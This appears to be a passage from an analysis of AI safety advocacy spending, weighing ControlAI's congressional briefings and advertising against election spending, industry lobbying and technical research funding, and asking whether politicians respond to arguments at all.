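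Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost in November. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, so candidates have less to fear from it than they did a year ago, though its donors could easily give it more.

At $10,000 each, $79 million would pay for nearly 15 briefings for every member of Congress, far more than any of them would attend. The first few million dollars would be well spent on briefings, but the next $50 million would not. Donors can spend much more on elections, but this year's results give them little reason to think it achieves much.

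### Advertising and research

ControlAI's $16 million of advertising is meant to get voters to help persuade lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues expect a budget of $50 million to raise their mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2% of subscribers act when the group asks them to contact their lawmakers, so one appeal to the larger list would prompt about 40,000 people to act. If each wrote to a representative and two senators, the average member of Congress would get about 220 messages, roughly half a day's mail. ControlAI intends to concentrate on a few states, which would make the messages much harder to miss.

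Technical research gets far more money than briefings. The research organisation FAR.AI alone won commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An independent donor argues in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that advocacy is the better choice, partly because so few people fund it. The donor tentatively prefers ControlAI to the other lobby groups because it is the most open about its work and the most focused on extinction. The donor doesn't expect any plan to succeed, but considers a global ban the least bad option.

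Some projects are short of money because they don't work, so a shortage alone doesn't justify funding them. Research and briefings also depend on each other. A law requiring companies to prove their systems are safe would work only if someone could check the proof, which nobody can do yet. Research on that problem will help little if companies can ignore the results. Because research gets far more funding than briefings, an extra million dollars would probably do more good if spent on briefings, until everyone at the top of the list has been briefed.

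### Do politicians listen to arguments at all?

A critic would object that politicians listen to voters and donors because they want to keep their jobs, and that a well-argued briefing changes only what they say in the meeting.

There is good evidence that campaign donors get more access to senior officials. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some randomly chosen offices that the supporters were donors, and those offices made senior people available three to four times as often as the others. The experiment did not measure the effect on votes, but an advocate who meets only junior aides has little chance of persuading anyone.

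The AI industry has plenty of access to politicians. Meta, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $17 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios, a rate of $68 million a year. Much of this lobbying concerns other subjects, such as children's online safety and copyright, but the same lobbyists meet the same politicians' offices when an AI bill comes up.

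However, campaign spending did badly this year where voters felt strongly. On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Rick Claypool, who studies campaign finance at the watchdog Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres. This supports the critic in a different way, because it suggests that advocates should talk to voters and leave politicians alone.

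ControlAI partly agrees. Miotti and colleagues write that governments seldom take bold positions on their own and mostly follow what the people around them are saying, and they would spend almost a third of their $50 million on advertising. But ControlAI refuses to support a moratorium on data centres because it wants only policies that deal with extinction. This is consistent and avoids winning support for the wrong reason, though it also gives up the one AI issue that is already influencing votes.

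Voters can force Congress to do something about AI, but they rarely specify what. A senator who wants to please people angry about data centres can block a few data centres, and the companies can keep trying to build superintelligence elsewhere. She won't see that the larger danger remains unless someone has explained it to her. Explaining it once to every member of Congress would cost about $5.4 million, roughly a third of what Public First spent on Alex Bores.
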